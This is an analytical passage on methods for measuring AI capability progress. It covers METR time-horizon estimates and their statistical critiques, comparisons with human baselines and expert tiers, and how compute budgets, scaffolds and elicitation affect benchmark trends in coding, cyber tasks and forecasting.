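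The last step is to plot the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. The earlier steps don't use release dates, so they don't force the horizons to grow exponentially. Kwa and colleagues applied the method to 13 frontier models from 2019 to 2025 and found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months, possibly faster from 2024. The best models at the time, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had horizons of around 50 minutes.

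### What the hours refer to

A 2-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The horizon also describes only an average, so a model with a 2-hour horizon doesn't have an even chance on every 2-hour task. Tasks of similar length can differ greatly in how hard they are for a model. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

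Task lengths are measured by how long the work takes skilled people who are new to the project. When Kwa and colleagues tested some of METR's own software changes, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The same model would therefore have a much shorter horizon if it were measured in maintainers' hours. But if the ratio were the same for tasks of every length, switching to maintainers' hours would not change the doubling time, just as converting hours to minutes does not.

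The 80% horizon is not fully independent of the 50% horizon, because each model's curve has only two parameters (METR, 2026), though people sometimes treat it as a separate check. A model that improves at very long tasks can end up with a shorter 80% horizon. If the model in the example improved this way while its 50% horizon stayed at 2 hours, β might fall from 0.46 to 0.30. Its 80% horizon would then drop from 15 minutes to 5, even if it had become no worse at short tasks. A Bayesian reanalysis, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, estimates that METR's 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude.

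### Why doubling times from two fields may not compare

A gain of g in log-odds multiplies a model's horizon by 2^(g/β), so the same gain lengthens the horizon more when the slope β is smaller. Suppose models in two fields improve by 0.46 in log-odds on every task, which raises a success rate of 50% to 61%. The horizon doubles in a field where β is 0.46, but grows by 4.6 doublings, or about 24 times, in a field where β is 0.1.

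| β per doubling of task length | Odds of success when length doubles | 50% horizon as a multiple of 80% horizon | Growth in horizon from a gain of 0.46 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | fall by 45% | 5 | 1.7 times |
| 0.46 | fall by 37% | 8 | 2 times |
| 0.25 | fall by 22% | 47 | 3.6 times |
| 0.10 | fall by 10% | about 15,000 | 25 times |

When models improve equally in two fields, the horizon grows faster in the field where task length affects success less. This effect of length is measured by β, the drop in log-odds of success each time task length doubles. If models in both fields gained 0.92 in log-odds every year, the horizon would double every six months where β is 0.46 and about every six weeks where β is 0.1. Someone who saw only the doubling times would conclude that the second field was progressing more than four times as fast.

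The third column of the table helps identify fields where hours are a poor measure of difficulty. With a slope of 0.1, a model with a 50% horizon of 2 hours has an 80% horizon of half a second, so success depends mostly on something other than task length. In METR's original paper, the 80% horizons on software tasks were roughly a fifth of the 50% horizons, which matches a slope of 0.6.

Log-odds are not necessarily the correct measure of progress, since a gain of 0.46 on one set of tasks may represent more skill than the same gain on another. But the growth rate of a horizon combines how fast models improve with how much harder longer tasks are. An employer who wants to know how long a job an AI can handle can use the horizons in both fields directly. To compare how fast two skills are improving, such as coding and hacking, researchers also need the slopes.

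### METR's comparison of nine benchmarks

METR tried to compare horizons across fields in July 2025, when the best models had horizons of about 100 minutes on its software tasks. For *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, Thomas Kwa used nine existing benchmarks that had public scores for many models and some way of estimating how long people take. Some of the times came from people who had done the tasks, and others were rough estimates. For example, one mathematics contest allows 180 minutes for 15 questions, and Kwa, who had taken it four times, estimated how that time should be divided between easy and hard questions.

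METR estimated both the horizon and the slope for benchmarks that had scores for individual tasks or difficulty levels. For benchmarks that published only overall scores, it assumed a slope of 0.6, the average on its own tasks. It excluded any benchmark on which more than half of the models had slopes below 0.25, because human time then predicts success too weakly.

Science questions, contest mathematics and programming had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more, which doubled every two to six months. Horizons for using a computer through its graphical interface were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate, about two years behind. Poor tools may explain part of that gap, because the paper introducing OSWorld, one of the computer-use benchmarks, traced 75% of the failures examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. Tesla's self-driving software, which METR assessed with a different method,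 improved much more slowly, doubling its horizon about every 20 months. No field showed growth clearly slower than exponential.

The similar growth rates are weaker evidence than the large difference in levels. METR had no slope for OSWorld and assumed 0.6. If the true slope were 0.3, the same rise in scores would represent roughly twice as many doublings, and the doubling time would be about half as long. METR found this kind of error when it checked its method on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark with a slope well above 0.6. Horizons calculated from only the overall scores and the assumed slope grew faster than those calculated with the measured slope, although the models and problems were similar.

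The slope can also change as models improve. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the time humans needed predicted GPT-4 Turbo's success fairly well but Gemini 2.5 Pro's poorly. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered so many questions correctly that its remaining errors had little to do with how long the questions took humans. A saturated benchmark can therefore produce a very long but meaningless horizon.

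The length of a video has little effect on whether a model answers questions about it correctly. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend would give it a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, but only because the decline is so shallow. To check whether irrelevant footage was hiding a relationship, METR ran GPT-4o mini on 3,000 questions with notes on which segments mattered. Each doubling of the relevant footage lowered the success rate by an estimated 0.9 percentage points, and the confidence interval included zero. METR suspects that answering a question about a longer video doesn't require more steps. People can also skip through a video, so its running time isn't the time they spend working.

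Price was no better as a measure of difficulty. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, what a job paid was not significantly related to whether OpenAI's o1 succeeded at it. A "dollar horizon", based on price instead of working time, would therefore have meant little.

The comparison didn't cover forecasting. A forecasting horizon would require evidence that models do worse on questions that take people longer to answer. The number of months until an event can't replace working time, for the same reason that a video's running time can't. METR also warns that people may build benchmarks mainly in fields where they expect rapid progress, and that benchmark tasks are easy to score and therefore easy to train on. Both would make growth in the nine benchmarks faster than growth across all kinds of work.

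### Human time and AI difficulty on METR's own tasks

Within a single field, extra length may also add more difficulty over one range of task lengths than over another. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian found this pattern in METR's own software tasks. They reanalysed METR's public data, which by then covered 228 tasks in 79 families and 26 AI models.

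METR's equation assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line with a spline, a smooth curve that can be steeper in some places than in others:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β f(log₂ t)

The function f converts human working time into difficulty for AI. It can never decrease, and it is the same for all 26 models. In a fuller version, each task's difficulty is the value of f for its length plus two deviations, one for the task's family and one for the task itself. This version also accounts for the tendency of a model's repeated attempts at a task to have the same result. The attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of sets, compared with about 60% expected if attempts were independent.

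The spline was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and nearly straight elsewhere, so METR's 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than its 2-minute tasks. A model that goes from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon has therefore improved much less than one that goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both horizons grew tenfold. The flat stretch works like a small β over that range of task lengths only.

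To check that the curve wasn't just following noise, Nguyen and Fithian fitted it to about four-fifths of the task families and predicted the results on the rest, repeating this until they had held out every family. They used 12 measures of accuracy, including versions of the Brier score. Both the spline and the fuller version scored better than a straight line on all 12. Much of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of their revised horizons fell outside METR's 95% confidence intervals.

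Nguyen and Fithian propose two tests for any time horizon. The first, which they call predictiveness, is whether human time predicts how difficult a task is for AI. If one model has a much longer horizon than another but is only slightly more likely to succeed on tasks of either horizon's length, the longer horizon doesn't reflect much greater ability. METR's tasks pass this test overall, but those that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes do poorly.

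The other test, comparability, is whether equal multiples of human time represent equal steps in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian check it by plotting the chance of success over time for tasks of seven lengths, from 15 seconds to 16 hours. The curves for 4 and 15 minutes run close together, but all seven would be about equally far apart if each fourfold increase in length added the same difficulty. METR's original equation couldn't have shown this because it uses a straight line, which assumes equal spacing.

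In their tests, Nguyen and Fithian assume much of what other critics dispute: that METR's tasks represent real work, that one number can describe a model's ability, and that human time is measured well and means the same thing on every task. A set of tasks could pass both tests and still be a poor sample of what software engineers do.

Outside software, the time a task takes humans may be a poor predictor of whether AI succeeds at it. Nguyen and Fithian report that Mertens and colleagues (2026) found only a weak link between the two on a broad range of economically relevant tasks. By the arithmetic above, a weak link makes horizons volatile, so small improvements can produce very short doubling times. Nguyen and Fithian point out that such tasks could still share a single scale of difficulty, but researchers would need to measure it with something other than working time.

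### The software trend since 2024

The seven-month doubling time is an average over six years, and recent models have progressed faster. After METR enlarged its set of tasks in early 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the new figures, put the doubling time for models from 2024 and 2025 at about 3.5 months. At that rate the horizon grows almost 11-fold a year, compared with about 3.3-fold at the seven-month rate.

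The best models then reached the end of the scale. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes, a figure discussed in AXRP's *47 - David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with one of the method's developers. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had a horizon of about 12 hours. In January, Cotra had predicted that the record would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March considered that much too low (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

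Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally. METR had few very long tasks, and many of the human times for those tasks were guesses. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of 3.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress at the recent pace. In May 2026, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports time horizons and a separate index called MCI. Some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Some of the new tasks would take people far longer than those in the original set, and others are more open-ended.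 Models remained weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. OpenAI reported the same week that its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original set.

Models can perform worse on some kinds of tasks and still improve on them about as quickly. Kwa and colleagues rated METR's tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or a changing environment. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but their performance improved at a similar rate on the messier and less messy halves.

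Errors in the human times also affect the estimated horizons more than their growth rate. METR treats the length of each task as exactly known, even when it comes from a few attempts or a guess. ErnestScribbler carried the uncertainty in those times through the whole calculation in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), and doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would multiply or divide them by 2.3. At a doubling time of 3.5 months, a factor of 2.3 equals a little over four months of progress.

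Doubling times are more robust because most errors of this kind act like a change of unit. If every human time is too short by half, every horizon is too short by half, and the time between doublings stays the same. Only an error that is proportionally larger or smaller for longer tasks can change the growth rate. ErnestScribbler notes that METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people, which would make the measured times of long tasks too short. The public data can't rule this out. If each true doubling of length were measured as only 0.9 of a doubling, a measured doubling time of 3.5 months would correspond to a true one of a little over three months.

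Kwa and colleagues found that an exponential curve fitted the horizons up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which rises towards infinity at a fixed date. But *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* found that four plausible growth models fit the later data almost equally well and give very different forecasts.

Predicted dates are sensitive to the doubling time, even if growth stays exponential. The original paper predicted that horizons would reach one month of work, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026, so reaching 167 hours would take 3.8 more doublings. That would happen in spring 2027 if horizons doubled every 3.5 months, and in spring 2028 if they doubled every seven months.

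### Whether the exponential comes from the human times

Lewis suggests that horizons grow exponentially because of how human completion times grow with difficulty. If each step up in difficulty multiplies the time people need, a model that improves by steps at a steady pace will have an exponentially growing horizon. METR's equation has this form. It gives the 50% horizon as 2^(α/β), so if the slope β is constant and ability α rises by the same amount each year, the horizon doubles at regular intervals.

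Nguyen and Fithian's results support this reading. Besides revised horizons, their analysis gives each model an ability score that doesn't depend on converting difficulty into time. When they shifted and stretched these scores to fit METR's logarithmic chart, the scores matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, and more closely than the revised horizons did. METR's exponential trend therefore corresponds closely to a roughly steady rise in ability. They add that if the relationship between time and difficulty does bend, the published figures shouldn't be called time horizons, although they remain useful as measures of ability.

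The same data therefore support exponential growth in the length of software tasks that models can do, but not in the models' ability. Progress in chess programs is similarly ambiguous because it is roughly linear in Elo ratings and exponential in the odds of beating a given opponent.

Time is arguably the more natural scale. Suppose a long task is a chain of steps and a model has the same small chance of a fatal mistake in each minute's worth of human work. Doubling the horizon then means halving the rate of mistakes, which has a clear meaning and a true zero. METR notes that Ord has proposed such a model. Under this model, the 50% horizon should be about 3.1 times the 80% horizon, because ln(0.5) is 3.1 times ln(0.8). Kwa and colleagues found a ratio of about five, so success falls off more gradually with length than a constant rate of mistakes would imply. One possible reason is that models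 can recover from mistakes, an ability to which Kwa and colleagues attribute part of the growth in horizons. The video benchmarks fit the argument better, since length had little effect there and METR suspects that longer videos don't add steps.

Lewis's suggestion explains why the curve is exponential, but not why the doubling time has fallen since 2024. The human time for a given task is the same whichever model is tested, so the doubling time can fall only if models gain ability faster or the frontier reaches task lengths at which extra time adds less difficulty. One such range is the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, which frontier models crossed between GPT-4, with a horizon of about 4 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That stretch can't account for much of the change in METR's chart, though, because METR's equation fits a straight line through it and the resulting horizons track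 ability closely.

The longer tasks that METR added in November need the same check. Nguyen and Fithian have data only up to about 30 hours, and see no reason why the relationship between time and difficulty should stay straight beyond that. If difficulty levels off again, horizons will rise sharply even if models keep improving at the same pace. If difficulty rises more steeply, horizons will appear to stall.

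## Human baselines: measuring progress by which people an AI outperforms

METR uses people to measure how long tasks are. Researchers can also compare models' performance with people's directly. They establish human baselines for several groups, such as members of the public, trained practitioners and the best experts in a field, and record when models first outperform each group. They can then compare progress in very different skills, such as programming and forecasting, by how long models took to get from one group's level to the next.

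### Percentiles, tiers and crossing dates

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal, sets out a percentile version of the method. It divides cognition into ten faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition. Testers would give AI systems and a large sample of people the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools. The sample would represent adults with at least an upper secondary education. A system's percentile on a faculty is the share of the sample that it outperforms, so a system at the 99th percentile on all ten would outperform 99% of the sample on each faculty.

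A percentile depends on who is in the sample. In 2023, OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had scored around the 90th percentile on the Uniform Bar Exam, a test for aspiring US lawyers. That is roughly its rank among people who take the exam in February, most of whom failed it the previous July. The same score ranks at about the 68th percentile among July candidates and an estimated 62nd among first-time takers. Among those who passed, it is slightly below the median.

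A tier is coarser than a percentile because it represents a whole group by one level, such as the median score of professional programmers, and a model has either passed that level or not. The crossing date is when the first model passes it.

### Why crossing dates survive a change of scale

Rescaling a test in a way that preserves the order of scores doesn't change the dates when models pass each group of people, because the group's score moves along with the models' scores. This lets researchers compare progress in skills measured in unrelated units. For example, if models took two years to go from the level of a typical amateur to that of a typical professional in coding, and four years in forecasting, rescaling either test this way wouldn't change those durations. Item response theory lacks a unit from outside the test, and the distance between two groups of people provides one.

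Averaging a group's scores can undo this advantage. If three experts score 50%, 60% and 98%, their mean is 69%, and a model that scores 75% has passed it. Averaging the same scores in log-odds gives the equivalent of 81%, which the model hasn't reached. The median is 60% either way, so it is the safer choice for a tier.

The date when models are predicted to match people also depends on the scale used to extrapolate scores. Suppose models rise from 50% to 73% in a year and the best people score 95%. Models will match them in just under one more year if the percentage keeps rising linearly, but in almost two if the log-odds do.

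### How long machines took to cross the human range

The research group AI Impacts has estimated how long machines took to go from novice level to matching the best people at several tasks. Its estimates for two games and one image recognition test differ widely.

| Task | Machines reached novice level | Machines passed the top human level | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 years |
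| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | over 30 years |
| ImageNet image recognition | 2012 | 2015 | 3 years |

*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (AI Impacts, 2020) defines the range as running from an Elo rating of about 800, a beginner's level, to 2882, the highest that any person had achieved. AI Impacts chose 2006 as the endpoint, when the program Rybka 1.2 had a rating of 2902. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but winning one match doesn't show that it was the stronger player overall. If the 1997 match were the endpoint, the crossing would have taken 40 years. The starting date is less certain, because it comes from a chart in a 1999 book that appears to give no source. The early evidence for Go is also poor, because *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) relies on informed guesses by people who knew the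 early programs.

These uncertainties can't explain the difference between decades and three years, but the width of the human range may explain part of it. In AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), the novices were five people, drawn from the researchers and their friends, who scored between 74% and 89%. The winning program in 2012 scored 84.7%, above their median of 81% but below the best of the five. The top human score was 94.9%, from the better of two annotators who had studied the image categories. Chess champions, by contrast, are the best of an enormous number of players and have trained for years. If people competed as seriously at labelling photographs, the best of them might well have stayed ahead of machines for longer.

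Burnell and colleagues point out that the uncertainty of the best score in a sample is difficult to quantify, which is a problem when that score is used as a tier. The best score also tends to rise as the sample grows, so "better than any human" is a harder standard in chess than in a test that few people have taken.

Human comparisons can't measure further progress once an AI outperforms everyone. The best chess program had a rating of 3558 by July 2020, 656 points above Rybka's in 2006. That is a gain of about 47 points a year, slightly faster than the average of 43 while programs were crossing the human range. A chart of the programs' percentile among human players would stay at 100% throughout those 14 years.

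### Equal percentile gains, unequal gains in performance

The difference in output between an average worker and an excellent one is larger in more complex jobs. Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch (1990), in *Individual differences in output variability as a function of job complexity*, found that the standard deviation of workers' output was about 19% of average output in simple jobs, 32% in moderately complex jobs and 48% in highly complex jobs.

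Suppose the average worker produces 100 units a day in both a simple job and a highly complex one, and output follows a bell curve with these standard deviations.

| Percentile among workers | Output in the simple job | Output in the complex job |
|---|---|---|
| 50th | 100 | 100 |
| 90th | 124 | 162 |
| 99th | 144 | 212 |

A model that goes from the 50th to the 90th percentile in both jobs gains 24 units of output in the simple job and 62 in the complex one, two and a half times as much. Conversely, a model whose output rises from 100 to 144 in both jobs reaches the 99th percentile in the simple job but only the 82nd in the complex one. Someone who looked only at percentiles would think it had improved more at the simple job.

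Within a single job, equal percentile steps also represent unequal gains in output. If output follows a bell curve, going from the 90th to the 99th percentile takes an increase 4.6 times as large as going from the 50th to the 59th. The difference can be much larger among top performers. *A Dynamic Network Model to Explain the Development of Excellent Human Performance* reports that productivity in science, sports, music and other fields is strongly skewed, with the most productive people ahead by orders of magnitude. If the number of people who reach a given level of output falls tenfold each time that level rises tenfold, going from the 99th to the 99.9th percentile means producing ten times as much.

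Crossing times have the same limitation. If models take twice as long to go from amateur to professional level in forecasting as in coding, the reason could be slower improvement or a wider gap between amateurs and professionals. Crossing times are still useful for practical questions, such as when a model becomes more useful than a typical professional.

*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing percentiles with logarithmic levels. If a share p of the world's population can answer a question, the question's level is −log_B(p). With a base B of 10, one person in ten succeeds at level 1, one in a hundred at level 2 and one in a thousand at level 3. This spreads out the top of the range, which percentiles compress into the last few points.

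Comparisons between skills depend on the base, which is how many times rarer success becomes with each step up a scale. Romero and colleagues estimated it from human test results, using an existing set of rubrics that rate questions from 0 to 5 on 18 kinds of demand. The base was about 32 for volume (roughly, how much work a question involves), 5 for knowledge and 1 for comprehension, where a step up made success hardly any rarer. A model that climbed one step on both volume and comprehension would therefore have passed far more people on volume.

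These bases are provisional because nobody has tested a representative sample of the world's population. Romero and colleagues asked language models to estimate worldwide success rates from the results of particular groups, such as schoolchildren. To check this method, they had the models predict a whole sample's results from a subgroup's. On a set of reasoning puzzles, the predictions were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average. On an international school test of mathematics and science, they were off by 12 to 16 points and tracked the true success rates less closely than the subgroup's uncorrected results did.

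### What counts as an expert

Tiers with the same name can represent very different levels of skill. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models first reached its expert baseline on open-ended chemistry and biology questions in 2024, and a model first completed expert-level cyber tasks in 2025. These dates don't show that AI mastered chemistry before hacking, because the chemistry and biology experts have PhD-level training, while expert-level cyber tasks typically require more than ten years of experience. Completing some of those tasks is also a lower standard than outperforming the professionals who do them.

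Forecasting researchers usually define the top tier as superforecasters, who are selected for their record of accurate predictions rather than for a degree or years of work. People selected for their results will usually be further above average than people selected for their qualifications. Models could therefore take longer to reach the top tier in forecasting than in a field that selects its top tier by qualifications, even if they improved equally fast in both.

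### Human expertise on the ECI scale

In March 2026, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* placed groups of people on the scale that underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index. The lab collected published human scores on the same benchmarks and treated each group as another model in the equation. A group's capability is the value that best fits its scores.

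| Group | Who belongs to it | Capability | When the frontier trend reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average Human | Crowd workers and other non-specialists | 0.55 | December 2022 |
| Skilled Generalist | People with advanced education in another field | 1.54 | February 2024 |
| Domain Expert | PhD-level specialists and expert professionals | 2.54 | May 2025 |
| Committee of Domain Experts | Experts' combined answers or team scores | 2.97 | no date given |
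| Top Performer | Elite performers, such as the top 5% of test-takers | 4.53 | October 2027 (projected) |

On the same scale, Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 2.54, equal to the Domain Expert, and GPT-5 scores 2.81. The dates come from a straight line through the scores of the three best models at each point in time, not from when a particular model first outscored a group, so they depend on the spacing of the scale. The line rises by about 0.8 units a year. At that rate, going from Domain Expert to Top Performer takes 29 months, about as long as the two previous steps combined.

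The newest models appear to be close to the line. Globaia, which charts Epoch AI's index, lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 in November 2026, 24 points above GPT-5. If one unit on the lab's scale still equals roughly 24 index points, a score of 174 is about 3.8 on that scale, well above the committee of experts but below the Top Performer. The conversion is approximate because the lab changed the set of benchmarks and refitted the scale.

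The human levels are less certain than the models' scores. Most groups' levels are based on only two to four data points. The Top Performer's level comes from two scores of 90%, one by a leading player on GeoBench and the other by a student with three International Mathematical Olympiad gold medals on difficult mathematics problems. In the four-axis index built in August, the same student is classed as a Domain Expert. One of the committee's two scores, 79.6% on a finance benchmark, is the rate at which experts agreed with one another, not a committee's test result. The lab's 95% interval for reaching the Top Performer, May 2027 to March 2028, doesn't include uncertainty about the Top Performer's own level.

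Before fitting the scale, the lab removed 8 of the 38 benchmarks because they were easy for people but had been hard for AI. These include ARC-AGI's abstract puzzles and VPCT, a visual test on which three volunteers scored 100%. When the lab included these benchmarks, the Average Human ranked above both the Skilled Generalist and the Domain Expert.

This happened partly because the equation estimates a test's difficulty mostly from models' scores, so a group that does well on a test where models do poorly is rated as highly capable. The groups also took different tests, with the Average Human's scores coming mostly from common-sense benchmarks and the Skilled Generalist's mostly from technical ones such as GPQA Diamond. On GPQA Diamond's science questions, PhD holders and students from other fields scored 21.9%, less than the 25% expected from guessing.

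To see how much the missing scores mattered, the lab assumed that generalists and experts would score 100% wherever average people scored above 90%. Most expert groups then moved back above the Average Human, whose level remained implausibly high. The lab suspects that scores from average people on hard benchmarks would correct the remaining errors.

More data could put the human groups in a sensible order, but people and models would still have different strengths. Most people score very high on abstract puzzles and close to chance on advanced science questions, while many models do the opposite, so no single number can describe both patterns. The claim that AI passed the average person in December 2022 therefore applies only to technical and scientific benchmarks.

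### What makes a human baseline sound

If people do badly because they are bored, rushed or poorly equipped, the baseline is too low and models appear to pass it too early. According to Romero and colleagues, a review of human baselines in AI evaluations by Wei and colleagues (2025) found samples that were small or chosen for convenience, different questions for people and models, and no reporting of uncertainty.

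*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, draws on that review. Under the standard, AI developers should report how many people took part, their qualifications, and how testers recruited and motivated them. Developers should also report the time allowed, the tools available, and any differences between the human and AI versions of the test.

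Sample size affects how precisely we can date when models overtake a human baseline. In a hypothetical example from the standard, 15 experts average 62%, with a 95% confidence interval of 51.7% to 72.3%. Models improving by 20 percentage points a year would take about a year to cross that interval.

Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, recommend giving people and algorithms matching questions, running a small pilot first, and reporting how much human performance varies. They also advise against using members of the research team as participants, a practice AI Impacts followed for ImageNet. Many published comparisons fall short of these standards. For example, one claim that an algorithm had beaten humans at classifying images was based on a single person's performance.

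Even a careful human baseline can produce several defensible numbers. For Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?*, about 40 strong mathematics students and subject experts competed in eight teams. They had four and a half hours to solve 23 problems, with internet access but no AI tools. The top three teams won prizes of $400 to $1,000, and the other participants received $150 each. The average team solved 19% of the problems, and 35% were solved by at least one team. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 22%, so it outperformed the average team but not all the teams combined.

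Both human figures are imperfect comparisons. No team had experts in all four of the advanced subjects, so the average probably understates what a well-chosen team could do. Counting a problem as solved if any team solved it gives people up to eight attempts, while the model had one. Epoch AI considers 20–30% a reasonable range for the human baseline on these problems.

The contest also had a different mix of difficulty from the full benchmark. Adjusting for this raises the two human figures to about 30% and 52%, but the same adjustment gives an estimate of 37% for o4-mini, which scored 19% on the full benchmark. The adjusted human figures may therefore be too high as well.

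Equal time is also hard to define. The model took 5 to 20 minutes per problem, while contestants who answered a survey had spent an average of about 40 minutes on their favourite one. Epoch AI expects that people would have done substantially better with more time, and cites research on machine-learning tasks in which people kept improving after AI systems had levelled off. Whether people or AI systems score higher can therefore depend on how long they have to work.

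## Adjusting scores for computing budget, tools and effort

AI systems' scores, like people's, depend on the time and equipment that testers allow. ARC-AGI-3, the third version of the abstract-puzzle benchmark, asks models to work out the rules of unfamiliar games. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up at its highest reasoning effort, at a cost of $26,098. In a second set-up, it scored 98.6% for $17,332. R&D World attributes the difference to an OpenAI adapter that manages the text the model has in view as it plays. At low reasoning effort the gap was larger, 17.5% against 98.0%.

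A score depends on both the model and how it was tested, so a trend over several years reflects better scaffolds, larger budgets and more attempts as well as better models. In June 2025, Sean Peters measured time horizons for hacking tasks by giving each model a single attempt per task. He then planned a larger study with three to five attempts, better prompts and, if possible, full agent scaffolds (Peters, 2025, *Extending cyber task horizons*). More attempts would mainly reduce noise, but better prompts and scaffolds would raise the scores. Anyone who combined the two sets of results into one trend would mistake that rise for progress by the models.

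Elicitation distorts comparisons most when it improves faster in one field than in another. Suppose better models double the time horizon every year in both coding and forecasting, and better scaffolds double it again each year in coding only. The measured horizon then grows fourfold a year in coding and twofold in forecasting, so coding appears to advance twice as fast, even though better models contribute equally to both.

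Testers can deal with this in four ways, each of which answers a different question.

| Method | What testers do | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget | Give every model the same computing budget and scaffold | How much have models improved under one set-up? |
| Equal cost | Compare results for the same money | What does a given sum buy? |
| Best known elicitation | Use the best methods available at each date | What could the strongest system do at that time? |
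| Full curve | Test each model at many budgets | How does performance depend on the budget? |

### The same budget for every model

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) limits models to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per task when it measures time horizons on its suite of narrow cyber tasks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that the cap makes results comparable over time and keeps the horizons measurable. Without the cap, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate the task length at which their success rate falls to 80%. Even with it, Claude Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt.

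AISI acknowledges that the cap understates what models can do, especially recent ones, because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* puts the number needed at thousands for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week of work. A cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. Older models would have failed most of those anyway, so the cap mainly lowers the scores of newer models, which could have finished some of them. No model with a budget below 30 million tokens completed The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours.

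Lyptus Research, an AI safety organisation, found a similar effect. Its study used 291 tasks with completion times calibrated by ten security professionals, according to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*. GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50% horizon of 3.1 hours with 2 million tokens per task and 10.5 hours with 10 million, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. This increase equals 1.8 doublings, or ten months of progress at the 5.7-month doubling time that Lyptus estimates for recent models.

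Some of the increase may come from giving the model another try. According to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the study, Lyptus reran the tasks the model had failed. This could turn unlucky failures into successes without turning any lucky successes into failures.

Lyptus also concluded that it was underestimating the rate of progress, but this doesn't follow from one model's result. If a larger budget multiplied every model's horizon by 3.4, as it did for GPT-5.3 Codex, the doubling time would stay the same. The rate would be underestimated only if newer models gained more from a larger budget than older ones, and AISI has evidence from several generations that they do.

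Unequal budgets can distort a chart in the opposite direction. On The Last Ones, AISI ran GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet only up to 10 million tokens, but ran the newest models up to 100 million. Comparing each model's score at its largest budget would count the effect of the extra tokens as improvement in the models. With 10 million tokens each, GPT-4o (August 2024) completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) completed 9.8. AISI found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59% and required no technical skill from the operator.

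### Plain models and complete systems

ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark of questions about future events, uses two leaderboards to separate the progress of models from the progress of systems built around them. The Baseline leaderboard covers models without tools, scaffolds or extra training. The Tournament leaderboard allows any enhancement, including web searches and ensembles, which combine several models' forecasts.

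On one set of questions, taken from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, measured progress was slower when models had more help. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reports that the best models' Brier scores improved by 0.036 a year on the Baseline leaderboard and by 0.015 a year on the Tournament leaderboard, which allows more help.

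The difference arose because the prompts for tournament models included the market's current forecast for each question, and several models copied it. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market's, and half of them were within 0.5 percentage points of the market's. Copying an accurate market gives a good score but leaves later models little room to improve. The Baseline figure is therefore the better measure of how fast the models' own forecasting improved on these questions.

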